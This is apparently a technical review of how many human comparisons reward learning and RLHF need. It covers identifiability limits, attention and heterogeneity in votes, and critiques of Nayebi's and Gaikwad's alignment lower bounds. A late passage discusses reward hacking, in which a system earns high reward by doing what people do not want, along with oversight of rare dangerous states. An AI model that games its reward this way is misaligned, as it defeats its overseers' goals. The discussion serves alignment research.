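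*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents an algorithm that combines both approaches for agents that act over many steps. Its regret over T rounds is at most on the order of √(κd³T), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it reaches an average shortfall of ε within about κd³/ε² rounds. Some earlier methods have regret that grows in proportion to d instead of d^1.5, but they require computations that are infeasible in practice. A second version of the algorithm collects comparisons in batches, so that several people can answer at once, and uses experimental design to choose the most informative comparisons.

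Plausible rules for choosing questions can also fail. An optimistic learner favours behaviour that might be the best. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that some optimistic methods keep collecting comparisons that leave important reward differences uncertain, and that their average shortfall may not shrink for exponentially many rounds. Li and Yan's own method collects comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the reward differences that matter most for improving the agent's behaviour, and its regret is polynomial in all the problem's parameters.

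It also helps to know what earlier teaching missed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows a robot how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The robot can detect from the demonstrations that this feature was poorly taught, so it asks her to choose between movements that differ in the cup's distance from people and explains what to look at. In simulations with few queries, starting from this diagnosis beat standard active learning by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, the diagnosis and the explanations each improved the learned reward.

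### Measured counts

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, measured how many comparisons a learner needs to personalise an assistive robot. In each round a user tries a new control setting and says whether it is better or worse than the previous one. The user's reward depends on eight outcomes, and the learner knows neither the reward function nor what outcomes a setting will produce. They simulated 30 users and counted the comparisons the learner needed to correctly predict 90% of choices between new pairs of outcomes.

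| How the learner chooses the next setting | Comparisons | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

The mutual-information method chooses the question whose answer should reveal most about the reward function. Boundary lookahead chooses the trial that would most reduce uncertainty across a set of undecided comparisons, and allows for the trial also teaching the learner what the robot's settings do. As the number of outcomes grew, the mutual-information method lost its advantage and eventually needed more comparisons than random choice.

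Most of the 413 comparisons were needed to judge near-ties accurately. The test pairs were spread evenly over four ranges of reward gap, starting at 0.02. When Park and Collins tested only pairs with a gap of at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 comparisons. Quadrupling the smallest gap cut the number of comparisons by a factor of about eight. The 1/gap² rule would give a factor of 16 if every test pair had the smallest gap, but many had larger ones. A developer who can tolerate mistakes about near-ties may need far fewer answers than one who wants 90% accuracy on all kinds of pairs.

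These users were simulated, and their reward functions were smooth. A real person would also get tired or change her mind over 14 hours of comparisons.

Drago and colleagues' simulations show that recovering every reward accurately can take many comparisons, even with only 45 rewards to learn (three states, three actions and five steps). At the least demanding setting they tested, their method took 342 rounds on average, with up to 180 comparisons per round, just to decide which chain of questions to use. When they widened the range of rewards from 1 to 5, it took 4,560 rounds, because more answers became nearly certain. But the estimated rewards were much more accurate than the guarantee required, so the formula probably overestimates the number of queries needed for typical problems.

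In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained four reward models for language models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on comparisons from one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
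| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The margin is the typical reward gap between two answers. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons link the options that appear in the test. For example, if people compare recipes only with recipes and poems only with poems, no number of answers will show whether they prefer a given recipe to a given poem. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, both focused on safety, did worst. SHP had the highest connectivity but smaller margins, and it came second to UltraFeedback.

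Thus 10,000 answers gave accuracies between 74% and 82%, depending on what people had compared. Collecting more answers doesn't by itself guarantee a better reward function. Pukdee and colleagues used another reward model to label the test pairs, so the percentages measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

In a separate simulation with 16 items, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the number of comparisons increased about a thousandfold, from 128 to 131,072.

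### One good policy or the whole reward function

Developers often want only a good policy, a rule for what to do in each state, and finding one can take far fewer comparisons than learning the reward function. Suppose the household robot acts for one step and cannot choose its state. Finding the best of four actions in each of 10 states takes 3 error-free comparisons per state, or 30 in total, while ranking all 40 state–action pairs takes at least 160.

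The known upper bounds for noisy answers differ in the same direction. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) gives a method whose regret is on the order of √(SAH⁴T), ignoring logarithmic factors. That bound implies an average shortfall of ε after about SAH⁴/ε² rounds. Doubling the number of state–action pairs doubles this count, but multiplies Drago and colleagues' count for the whole reward function by 16. The ratio between the two counts is not a proven gap, because they measure different errors and better methods might reduce either count.

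*The Minimax Complexity of Preference-Based Decision Making in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* concerns policies with several objectives, such as speed and safety. A learner can choose the best policy for someone whose trade-offs between the objectives are unknown, without recovering the underlying rewards. The paper's upper and lower bounds match, and they depend on the number of objectives and the shape of the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

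Developers need even fewer comparisons if they penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as they usually do. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes results in which about 1/ε samples are enough, while the classical lower bound is about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. With the penalty, the best policy changes smoothly as the reward changes, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of that error. This is consistent with the classical bound because the shortfall now includes the penalty, so a policy is scored partly on how close it stays to the original model.

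A policy learned from so few answers may not be safe when circumstances change. If someone locks a door and the robot's best action is no longer available, the 30 answers may not be enough to determine which of the other actions is least bad. If a new building lets the robot choose which room to enter, it also needs comparisons between states, which it lacks. Drago and colleagues note that learning a good policy requires accurate rewards only in the parts of the problem that the policy visits. A reward function that is accurate everywhere can guide a different agent, or the same agent in a changed environment.

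Safety in new situations therefore requires something closer to learning the whole reward function. The rewards don't have to be accurate for every conceivable outcome, but they must be accurate for those an agent could bring about after a change, including bad ones its current policy avoids.

Park and Collins found some evidence for this in their simulations. After 1,000 comparisons, boundary lookahead and the mutual-information method chose about equally good settings for the original robot. The researchers then restricted four of the robot's eight controls in 210 different ways, as new hardware or safety rules might, and let each method choose again without asking more questions. Boundary lookahead came closest to the best available setting. It had learned more about comparisons that didn't affect the original choice.

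Ranking bad options takes especially many questions if people only name the best of several options. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that the number of questions needed with this kind of feedback has a lower bound proportional to 1/(pε²), where p is the chance that the least popular option wins. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the bound becomes 100 times as large. An option that almost never wins might be slightly worse than the others or catastrophic, and the answers give little evidence of which. To find out, developers have to ask people to compare bad outcomes with each other, which they wouldn't need to do if they only wanted one good policy.

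## When does more feedback of the same kind not help?

Reward learning can fail because people have given too few answers, or because no number of such answers could settle the matter. Detecting a reward gap of 0.01 takes about 108,000 noisy answers, but a developer who can afford them will succeed. Other problems remain however much the developer spends. Consider two populations that choose between answers A and B:

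- Everyone is torn and picks A half the time.
- Half the people always pick A, and the other half always pick B.

Suppose that in one population half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B, while in another each person picks A or B with equal probability every time. If each person votes once, anonymously, both populations split about 50–50, and collecting more votes would not distinguish them. A fact about preferences is identifiable from a kind of feedback if populations that differ in that fact always give answers with different long-run frequencies. Single anonymous votes therefore cannot identify whether people have a lasting disagreement.

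*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third population, in which nobody prefers either answer but everyone has to choose one on the form. Developers might want to average out the noise in the first population, train separate models for the two camps in the second, and ask a better question in the third. They can't determine which population they have from the votes alone, whatever test they use.

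Two changes to the questions would distinguish the three populations. If developers ask a person the same question twice, her answers always match in the second population but only half the time in the other two. If they add a "neither" option, everyone in the third population chooses it. The repeat test assumes that a person's two answers are independent once her tastes are fixed, so someone who repeats her first answer from memory would wrongly seem to have a firm preference.

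### Misleading answers

People can also be consistently wrong about certain subjects. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) models this with two possible reward functions that differ only in a fraction α of situations, here called hard. In hard situations, people pick the better action with probability ½ + ε if the first reward function is the true one, and ½ − ε if the second is. Elsewhere, they pick either action with probability ½. Following the best policy for the wrong reward function gives an average loss of γ, and the learner will accept an average loss of at most η.

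Gaikwad proves that after n queries, a learner who doesn't know which situations are hard must still expect a loss of at least

(γ/4) · exp(−4nαε · atanh(2ε))

under one of the two reward functions. For small ε the exponent is about −8nαε². A learner who can recognise the hard situations is supposed to need at most

(1/(2αε²)) · ln(γ/η)

queries. If 1% of situations are hard, people pick the better action there 60% or 40% of the time, and the learner wants to reduce the loss to a tenth of γ, this comes to 5,000 × 2.303, or about 11,500 queries. That figure counts every situation the learner looks at. It can skip the ones that aren't hard, so people have to judge only about 115.

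The theorem doesn't support Gaikwad's claim, in the paper's online abstract, that a learner without this ability needs exponentially many samples. In the formula, the unavoidable loss shrinks exponentially as n grows, which helps the learner. Setting this loss to a tenth of γ gives n ≈ 1,130, fewer than the 11,500 queries that are supposed to be enough for the better-informed learner. Both numbers grow like 1/(αε²). The proof never uses the learner's ignorance of where the hard situations are, so the lower bound applies equally to a learner who knows, and it establishes no gap between the two.

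A more serious problem is that the assumptions allow two different reward functions to produce identical answers. In a hard situation with two actions, X and Y, suppose that if the first reward function is true, X is better and people pick it 60% of the time. If the second is true, Y is better and people pick it only 40% of the time. People pick X 60% of the time in both cases, so the learner can't tell which reward function is true, however many answers it gets. Recognising the situation as hard doesn't help either. Gaikwad's proof for the better-informed learner relies on counting how often people choose the better action, but the learner can't count that without already knowing which action is better.

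With two actions, the upper bound of 11,500 is false as stated, and the lower bound is true but much too weak. Both formulas make sense if people pick the better action 60% of the time under either reward function, but then each answer is weak evidence rather than misleading, and the learner only needs more answers. The paper's latest version describes simulations but reports no results from them.

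If the feedback is misleading, the learner needs to know both where it is biased and in which direction. A different source could provide that information. In Gaikwad's model, one reliable judgment about one hard situation, perhaps from an expert with time to check, would be enough to decide between the two reward functions.

### Limited attention

An even split between two answers may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way evaluators rarely notice. Xing models both cases with log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more often people pick one answer than the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gap. In Xing's model, they equal the gap multiplied by the attention evaluators give that pair, plus a default tendency such as a liking for long answers.

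Halving attention has the same effect as halving the gap, so it quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better. If attention is zero, no number of answers is enough.

Attention that varies between pairs causes a different problem. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C are worded almost alike, so C's error stands out beside B but not beside A. There are no default tendencies. The numbers follow one of Xing's examples:

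| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores can reproduce these percentages. To match the first two pairs, A's score must be 0.4 above B's and B's must be 2.0 above C's. That puts A 2.4 above C, but the log-odds from the votes on A and C are only 0.4. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of options. Here the cycle from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. If attention were the same for every pair, the sum would be zero, and the fitted scores would be the true rewards on a different scale.

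Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model anyway. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives scores of 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C. The model ranks B first, although A is the best answer and beats both B and C.

Pukdee and colleagues explain that when no scores can reproduce people's choices, the fit approaches the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. The result therefore depends partly on which pairs the developers chose. If people compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fit would put A first, even though nobody's values had changed.

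Pukdee and colleagues also ran their 16-item simulation with choices that no Bradley–Terry model could reproduce. As the number of comparisons again grew about a thousandfold, the fitted scores' error relative to the best available scores fell steadily from 0.25 to 0.07. But the predicted probabilities remained inaccurate, with an average error that fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when the model's assumptions held. The researchers warn that the assumptions may fail when developers create the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, which makes the two answers depend on each other.

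### Why a better reward model is not a cure

A more flexible model, such as a larger neural network, could predict all three percentages in the table exactly, but its predictions still wouldn't determine the rewards. Suppose A's reward were 10 instead of 2. The same votes would result if attention were 0.044 for A against B and 0.04 for A against C. The votes therefore can't show whether A is slightly or far better than the others. Xing proves that if evaluators may also have default tendencies, any rewards fit the votes, including rewards that make C the best answer. A statistical prior can favour one explanation, but the choice then comes from the prior, not the votes.

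Xing found some evidence of the problem in 15,001 real votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. The part of the log-odds that no scores could represent made up 4.2% of their total variation. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The practical loss was small, at about 0.003 bits per comparison. Uneven attention may not be the cause, since combining votes from different people on different prompts can have the same effect. The excess was also weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

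Other evidence about the evaluator, such as response time, can help distinguish a close call from a difference that choices alone don't reveal. Xing looked at an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time contained 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is simpler than judging essays, and a slow answer might have other causes, but annotation platforms usually record response times already.

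### One comparison per person

Even if everyone pays full attention, one comparison per person can hide how tastes vary across a population. As in the earlier example of formal and informal answers, a population whose two halves have exactly opposite tastes splits 50–50 on every pair, just as an indifferent population does. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) propose letting each person choose from three answers instead of two in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

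Suppose a formal, a neutral and an informal answer have rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for half the users, and −3, 0 and 3 for the other half. The table compares these users with people who are indifferent:

| | Indifferent users | Divided users |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the answers | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Formal, neutral, informal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 48%, 5%, 48% |

The neutral answer ties with each of the other two in a direct contest, but almost nobody picks it when both of the others are available. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three options per person, without a full ranking, identifies the whole distribution of weights if there are unlimited people and the options vary enough. The result depends on values being weighted sums of known features.

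Later work extends this to populations in which people who like one answer also tend to like another. Suppose two answers are formal and nearly identical, a third is informal, and every pair splits 50–50. In a three-way choice, the informal answer gets about half the votes if the same people like both formal answers, but a third if people's tastes for the three answers are unrelated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify such correlations and that best-of-three choices can. It also gives an efficient method of estimating them, with guarantees for a finite number of answers. Another solution is to ask each person for two linked comparisons, as described earlier for people who value weighted sums of features.

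A developer who wants only the population's average reward still cannot ignore these differences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average either, which is why distortion can stay above 1 even with unlimited comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, has the same limitation. *The Sign Estimator* explains that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

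According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about who gave each answer can help substantially, and full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best single policy. If each annotator answers several questions, developers can use Chidambaram and colleagues' method to sort annotators into types by their answers and train a model for each type.

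### Preferences and irrationality

All these remedies assume a known connection between what people value and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's values from her behaviour alone, without knowing that connection. They describe the person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns her rewards into behaviour, including all her biases.

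Suppose Ann smokes every day and says that she wants to quit. At least four explanations fit:

- She wants to quit, but her planner gives too much weight to cravings.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, including complaining about it, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and she always picks the worst action for her goals.
- She wants nothing, and her planner would produce this behaviour whatever her rewards were.

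The observer can't rule out any of these explanations by watching Ann for longer, because each can predict everything she does in every situation. Asking her more questions doesn't help either, since her answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. An agent that tries to help Ann without further assumptions therefore can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible, whatever it does.

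When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any such program also determines Ann's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last three explanations are only slightly longer than that description. For example, the second needs only a reward of 1 for whatever Ann does and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward.

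The first explanation is probably longer, because it must specify how strong each of Ann's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and support it with evidence about the complexity of human biases. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer.

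We may not need to consider every conceivable planner. Assuming that people usually act in their own interests when a choice is easy, such as taking $10 instead of $5, is enough to rule out the third explanation. The Bradley–Terry model relies on a stronger assumption, that people choose an option more often the more they value it. This allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so if we applied the model to Ann, we would infer from her daily smoking that she values smoking. The query counts in reward learning therefore depend on an assumption that the answers can't establish.

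Other assumptions allow for people making systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who specified biases such as short-sighted planning and estimated their strength together with people's preferences. Another approach starts with a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit a person's systematic ones. If a learner can first observe a person on tasks where her goals are known, it can learn how she plans and use that to interpret her behaviour elsewhere, but only if she makes similar mistakes in both settings.

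Armstrong and Mindermann agree that minimal assumptions might be enough. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. But these judgments vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked. Almost everyone would agree about why Ann takes the $10, but two developers who disagree about whether her smoking is a choice or a failure of will could watch her for years and still disagree about what would help her.

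## Is there a lower bound on aligning AI with human values as such?

Each lower bound so far applies to one kind of problem, such as splitting items or fitting a reward function, and we can often avoid it by asking a different kind of question or accepting a weaker standard. A bound on alignment itself would be harder to avoid. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) tries to prove one that holds for every method, even if people and AI systems are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but the bound he states for all methods is too small to support this unless human values consist of an enormous number of separate objectives.

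### How rational people come to agree

Nayebi treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement, an approach that goes back to a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann. Suppose Ann and Ben start with the same beliefs, called a common prior, and then learn different things. Aumann proved that if they are rational and their estimates of some probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the theorem to approximate common knowledge and gives a bound on how far apart the estimates can then be.

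For example, Ann and Ben have each read a different report on a policy, and each report was equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The policy has no chance of success if both reports are unfavourable. A favourable report adds 2/3 to that chance if it is Ann's and 1/3 if it is Ben's. Ann's is favourable and Ben's is not, so she starts with an estimate of 83% and he starts with 33%. When Ann announces 83%, Ben infers that her report was favourable and changes his estimate to 67%. When he announces 67%, she infers that his report was unfavourable and changes her estimate to 67% too.

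Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that conversations need not be impractically long to reach agreement. If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates, they agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. His proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over everything the two might have learned. While they still disagree, each message raises this average by more than δε², and the average can never exceed 1.

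64 messages are enough for two people to agree within 25 percentage points with 75% probability, on any topic and however much either person knows. But working out the true answer can take about as many bits as one person's entire relevant knowledge. Aaronson concluded that communication is not a major barrier to agreement. The highest lower bound he could prove for all protocols was on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

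### From two people to many objectives

Nayebi drops the common prior and allows more agents and more topics. His framework uses these quantities:

- M is the number of objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1.
- N is the number of agents. It counts AI systems as well as people, so it is not the n of earlier sections.
- D is the number of possible states for each objective. For a chatbot, a state could be a prompt together with everything the model did in response.
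- ε is the largest difference in expected scores that the agents will tolerate.
- δ is the permitted chance of failure.
- ν measures how far apart two agents' initial beliefs are. If Ann gives two states probabilities of 70% and 30%, and Ben gives them 45% and 55%, the gaps are 0.25 and 0.25, so ν is 0.5.

The agents have agreed when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. The table gives the main results and their values for 100 objectives, ten agents, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.1, ν = 0.5 and 2²⁰ (about a million) states, leaving out constants.

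| Result | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, all protocols | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits | 66,000 |
| Lower bound, "smooth" protocols | Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits | 71,000 |
| Lower bound, a narrower class | Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) bits | 5.2 billion |
| Upper bound, unlimited computing power | O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages | 10¹⁹ |

The general bound of 66,000 bits is about eight kilobytes, or a few pages of text. The bound is nearly the same for "smooth" protocols, which leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than they were at the start.

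The third bound is far larger, but it depends on two restrictions. The agents must reconcile their beliefs about the states into a common prior before they work towards agreement on the scores. Each bit they send can also change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor. Nayebi considers this realistic because people usually change their minds gradually. But this restriction excludes even a definite answer to a comparison query, which would rule out some states altogether. The 5.2 billion bits would take 166 years to send at one per second, but agents who can give definite answers or skip the reconciliation might need far fewer.

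Nayebi describes his upper and lower bounds as closely matched, apart from polynomial terms in M, N, ε and δ. In the example, those terms account for nearly all of the 10¹⁹ messages. Replacing the bound used in this calculation, which grows with 1/δ², with Aaronson's bound for several agents, which grows with 1/δ, reduces the total to about 10¹⁴.

### Counting the same bits twice

If the factor N² were right, doubling the number of people would quadruple the communication required. The conference paper leaves the proof to a longer version. In an early draft, the proof gives every agent a private number between 0 and 1 for each objective and defines the score as half the sum of these numbers. Any two agents need about log(1/ε) bits about each other's numbers before their estimates can match. The proof adds up these bits over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs.

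However, the same bits can serve many pairs of agents at once. Suppose each agent uses six bits per objective to tell everyone which 64th of the range contains her number. Any two agents' estimates then differ by at most 1/128, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. For 100 objectives, this takes 6,000 bits with ten agents and 600,000 with 1,000 agents, while the formula with N² gives 664 million for 1,000 agents. No constant factor can make the N² formula hold for this example, because the ratio between the formula and the bits actually needed keeps growing with N.

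In Nayebi's setup, agents broadcast their messages, and the bound is supposed to cover every protocol. Even if agents could speak only in pairs, one of them could collect all the numbers and send everyone the total, so the amount of communication would still grow roughly in proportion to N.

The example also breaks the framework's requirement that scores lie between 0 and 1, because half the sum of N numbers can be as large as N/2. If we rescale the score to an average, each agent's number can change it by at most 1/N. With 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, all the agents then agree to within the tolerance before exchanging any messages.

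The proposition could still be true, because a different set of objectives might require N² log(1/ε) bits, but this proof supports at most linear growth in N. Nayebi regards the number of objectives as the more basic obstacle, because people mostly need AI systems to agree with them and care less whether the systems agree with each other.

### How many objectives are there?

The factor M is better justified. In the example, an agent's numbers for different objectives are unrelated, so bits about one objective give no information about another, and 100 objectives take 100 times as many bits as one.

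Computer scientists don't usually call linear growth intractable, though. For one person, a million unrelated objectives would take about 6.6 million bits at ε = 0.01, which is less than a megabyte. Collecting those bits through comparisons at ten seconds each would take 2.1 years without a break, which is a serious burden but not an exponential one. Nayebi gets exponential growth by assuming that the number of objectives is itself exponential, for instance that there is a separate objective for every state, so the exponential comes from the assumption, as it does with unrestricted valuations.

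The framework gives no evidence that human values are like this, and M depends on how we divide those values up. If a person values outcomes by a weighted sum of 100 known features, agreeing on the 100 weights also settles how she ranks a billion outcomes. If we instead combined everything she cares about into one overall score, M would be 1, but agreeing on one expected score would give an AI system very little guidance on how to choose between actions.

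The bound is also a worst case, and human objectives and beliefs may not require this much communication.

Nayebi defends the idealised assumptions as deliberate, arguing that if perfectly rational agents who exchange clear messages need a lot of communication to agree, then noise, limited reasoning and lying can only increase the amount needed. This is a good argument for a bound on all protocols. It doesn't apply to the figure of 5.2 billion bits, because that bound covers only a restricted class of protocols, and real people and AI systems can use others.

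### What limited computing power adds

Nayebi also studies agents with limited computing power, who can score any given state and draw random samples from one another's initial beliefs. His method for them takes time proportional to B raised to the power N²D, plus a second exponential term, where B is at least 40/ε. With only two agents (N = 2), ten states (D = 10) and a generous tolerance (ε = 0.5), the first term is at least about 10⁷⁶.

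He gives an even larger number for agents whose conversation is indistinguishable from one between ideal reasoners. Two such agents with a common prior, one objective and tolerances of 0.5 would need a number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long. He compares this with the number of atoms in the universe.

Both figures are upper bounds, so a better method might be much faster, as happened with envy-free cake cutting.

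Nayebi does prove one exponential lower bound, for methods that rely on this kind of sampling. Suppose two agents have nearly the same beliefs but disagree about a very rare state. If their beliefs differ by ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to find the difference. Nayebi sets ν at about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so with 20 states the agents need about 485 million samples.

With a difference that small, however, the agents almost agree before they receive any private information. Their expected scores for any objective then differ by at most ν/2, which here is about one part in a billion. They need the samples only because the method requires them to reach a common prior first.

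A rare state can still matter enormously if it is a catastrophe, and Nayebi says objectives can be defined to focus on such states. He concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something people don't want, is unavoidable somewhere in a large enough state space. His proof is about detecting differences in belief and doesn't model a system that exploits its reward, so it supports only the weaker claim that random sampling will miss rare dangers. That claim is enough to justify his practical advice that overseers should concentrate their checks on the states where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of covering every state equally.

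### Agreement without understanding

Agents can also meet the framework's standard while knowing very little. Suppose an AI system has to choose between a red gift and a blue one for Ann. The gifts are wrapped, and only the system knows that the left one is red, while only Ann knows that she wants red. Both estimate a 50% chance that she will like the left gift. They agree exactly without exchanging any bits, but the system has no idea which gift to give her. It would know if Ann sent a single bit telling it that she wants red.

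Aaronson said that his results concern agreement among the agents, whether or not they are right about the world. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the estimate people agree on is approximately correct.

The loss can be very large. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents who see different evidence and share the reward from a single action. In some of its examples, 20 bits of communication would be enough for the best decision, but the agents immediately agree on an action worth at most about 0.001 out of a maximum of 1. If they continue until the agreed action would never change again, they are guaranteed at least that much, but in other examples this takes exponentially more bits than telling each other everything.

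Bedaywi and colleagues also show that when a short conversation can lead to a good decision, their algorithm efficiently finds one whose length doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. However, it can be exponentially longer than the shortest such conversation. If the best conversation takes ten bits, an efficient method that always guarantees a perfect decision may need at least 256 bits, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their algorithm also requires a known probability distribution over what the two agents see.

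Nayebi's framework also assumes that all agents can score any state on every objective, but disagree about which state they are in. To represent an AI system that doesn't know what Ann wants, we have to make her wishes part of the state, as in the gift example. An agreement bound then gives the amount the two must say to stop disagreeing, which may be much less than the system needs to hear to help her.

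Nayebi defends a standard of safety relative to people's own preferences, arguing that nobody has found an absolute definition that works outside simple examples. That is reasonable, but the system still has to know what those preferences are.

### Agreement checked against outcomes

Agreement is more valuable when the people who agree can correct their views against what actually happens. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel et al., 2024) considers a doctor and a diagnostic model that have different information about each patient. They take turns predicting the outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then both receive the actual outcome.

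Each party has to be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, but neither has to be perfectly rational or share the other's initial beliefs. The calibration must hold separately for each prediction the other party has just made. For example, in cases where the doctor says 40% and the model answers 70%, the outcome must occur 70% of the time. The model's average squared error in these cases is therefore lower than the doctor's by 0.3², or 0.09. Every round of disagreement reduces the error, and the error can't fall below zero, so long disagreements must be rare.

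Collina and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of cases, the two agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of the cases. This matches Aaronson's bound but doesn't assume a common prior. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds. If they tell each other only which treatment they would choose, 1/(εδ) rounds (here, 100) are enough, regardless of the number of possible outcomes. With N parties and numerical predictions, the bound is 2N/(ε²δ) rounds, which grows linearly with N. None of these bounds depends on the number of states.

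These protocols need a true outcome to check predictions against, such as whether a hospital patient recovered. When the question is whether a policy is good by someone's own standards, there may be no such outcome, and a person would have to judge instead. Those judgments are also human feedback, but they aren't included in the count of rounds.

### A floor from limited memory

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, derives a lower bound from differences in memory instead of differences in belief. Two agents watch the same events, but the one with less memory can't tell apart some histories that the other can. In one of his simulations, the first agent distinguishes 781 classes of history and the second only 289. If all classes are equally common, the first must send at least log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 ≈ 1.4 bits per step for the second to follow what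 it intends. With fewer bits, the second can't distinguish some situations in which the first intends to act differently.

The minimum falls if some classes are much more common than others. When the simulated agents behaved nearly optimally, they kept returning to the same few situations, and the minimum fell from 1.4 bits to 0.08.

Nixon applies the bound to RLHF and predicts that alignment will require more communication as the gap in capacity between the person and the AI system grows. But his theorem is about messages from the agent that can make more distinctions to the one that can make fewer, and in RLHF the person's comparisons go in the opposite direction. If the system can make every distinction the person can, it already knows which of the person's classes applies, so the formula gives no lower bound on how much feedback the person must provide. The bound is better suited to oversight,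 where a person has to understand what a more capable system is doing.

Nixon acknowledges that the theory can't yet give a number for any real system, because nobody knows how to count the classes that a person or a large model distinguishes. The formula also counts distinctions that nobody cares about. An AI system might distinguish thousands of shades of paint, but a person who wants the wall to be blue doesn't need to hear about them.

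### A short list of values

Nayebi says his result doesn't rule out alignment but forces developers to choose carefully which values to align AI with. He proposes that they look for small sets of values that most people could accept. A coding assistant, for example, needs to write working, well-documented code but doesn't have to share its users' views on ethics.

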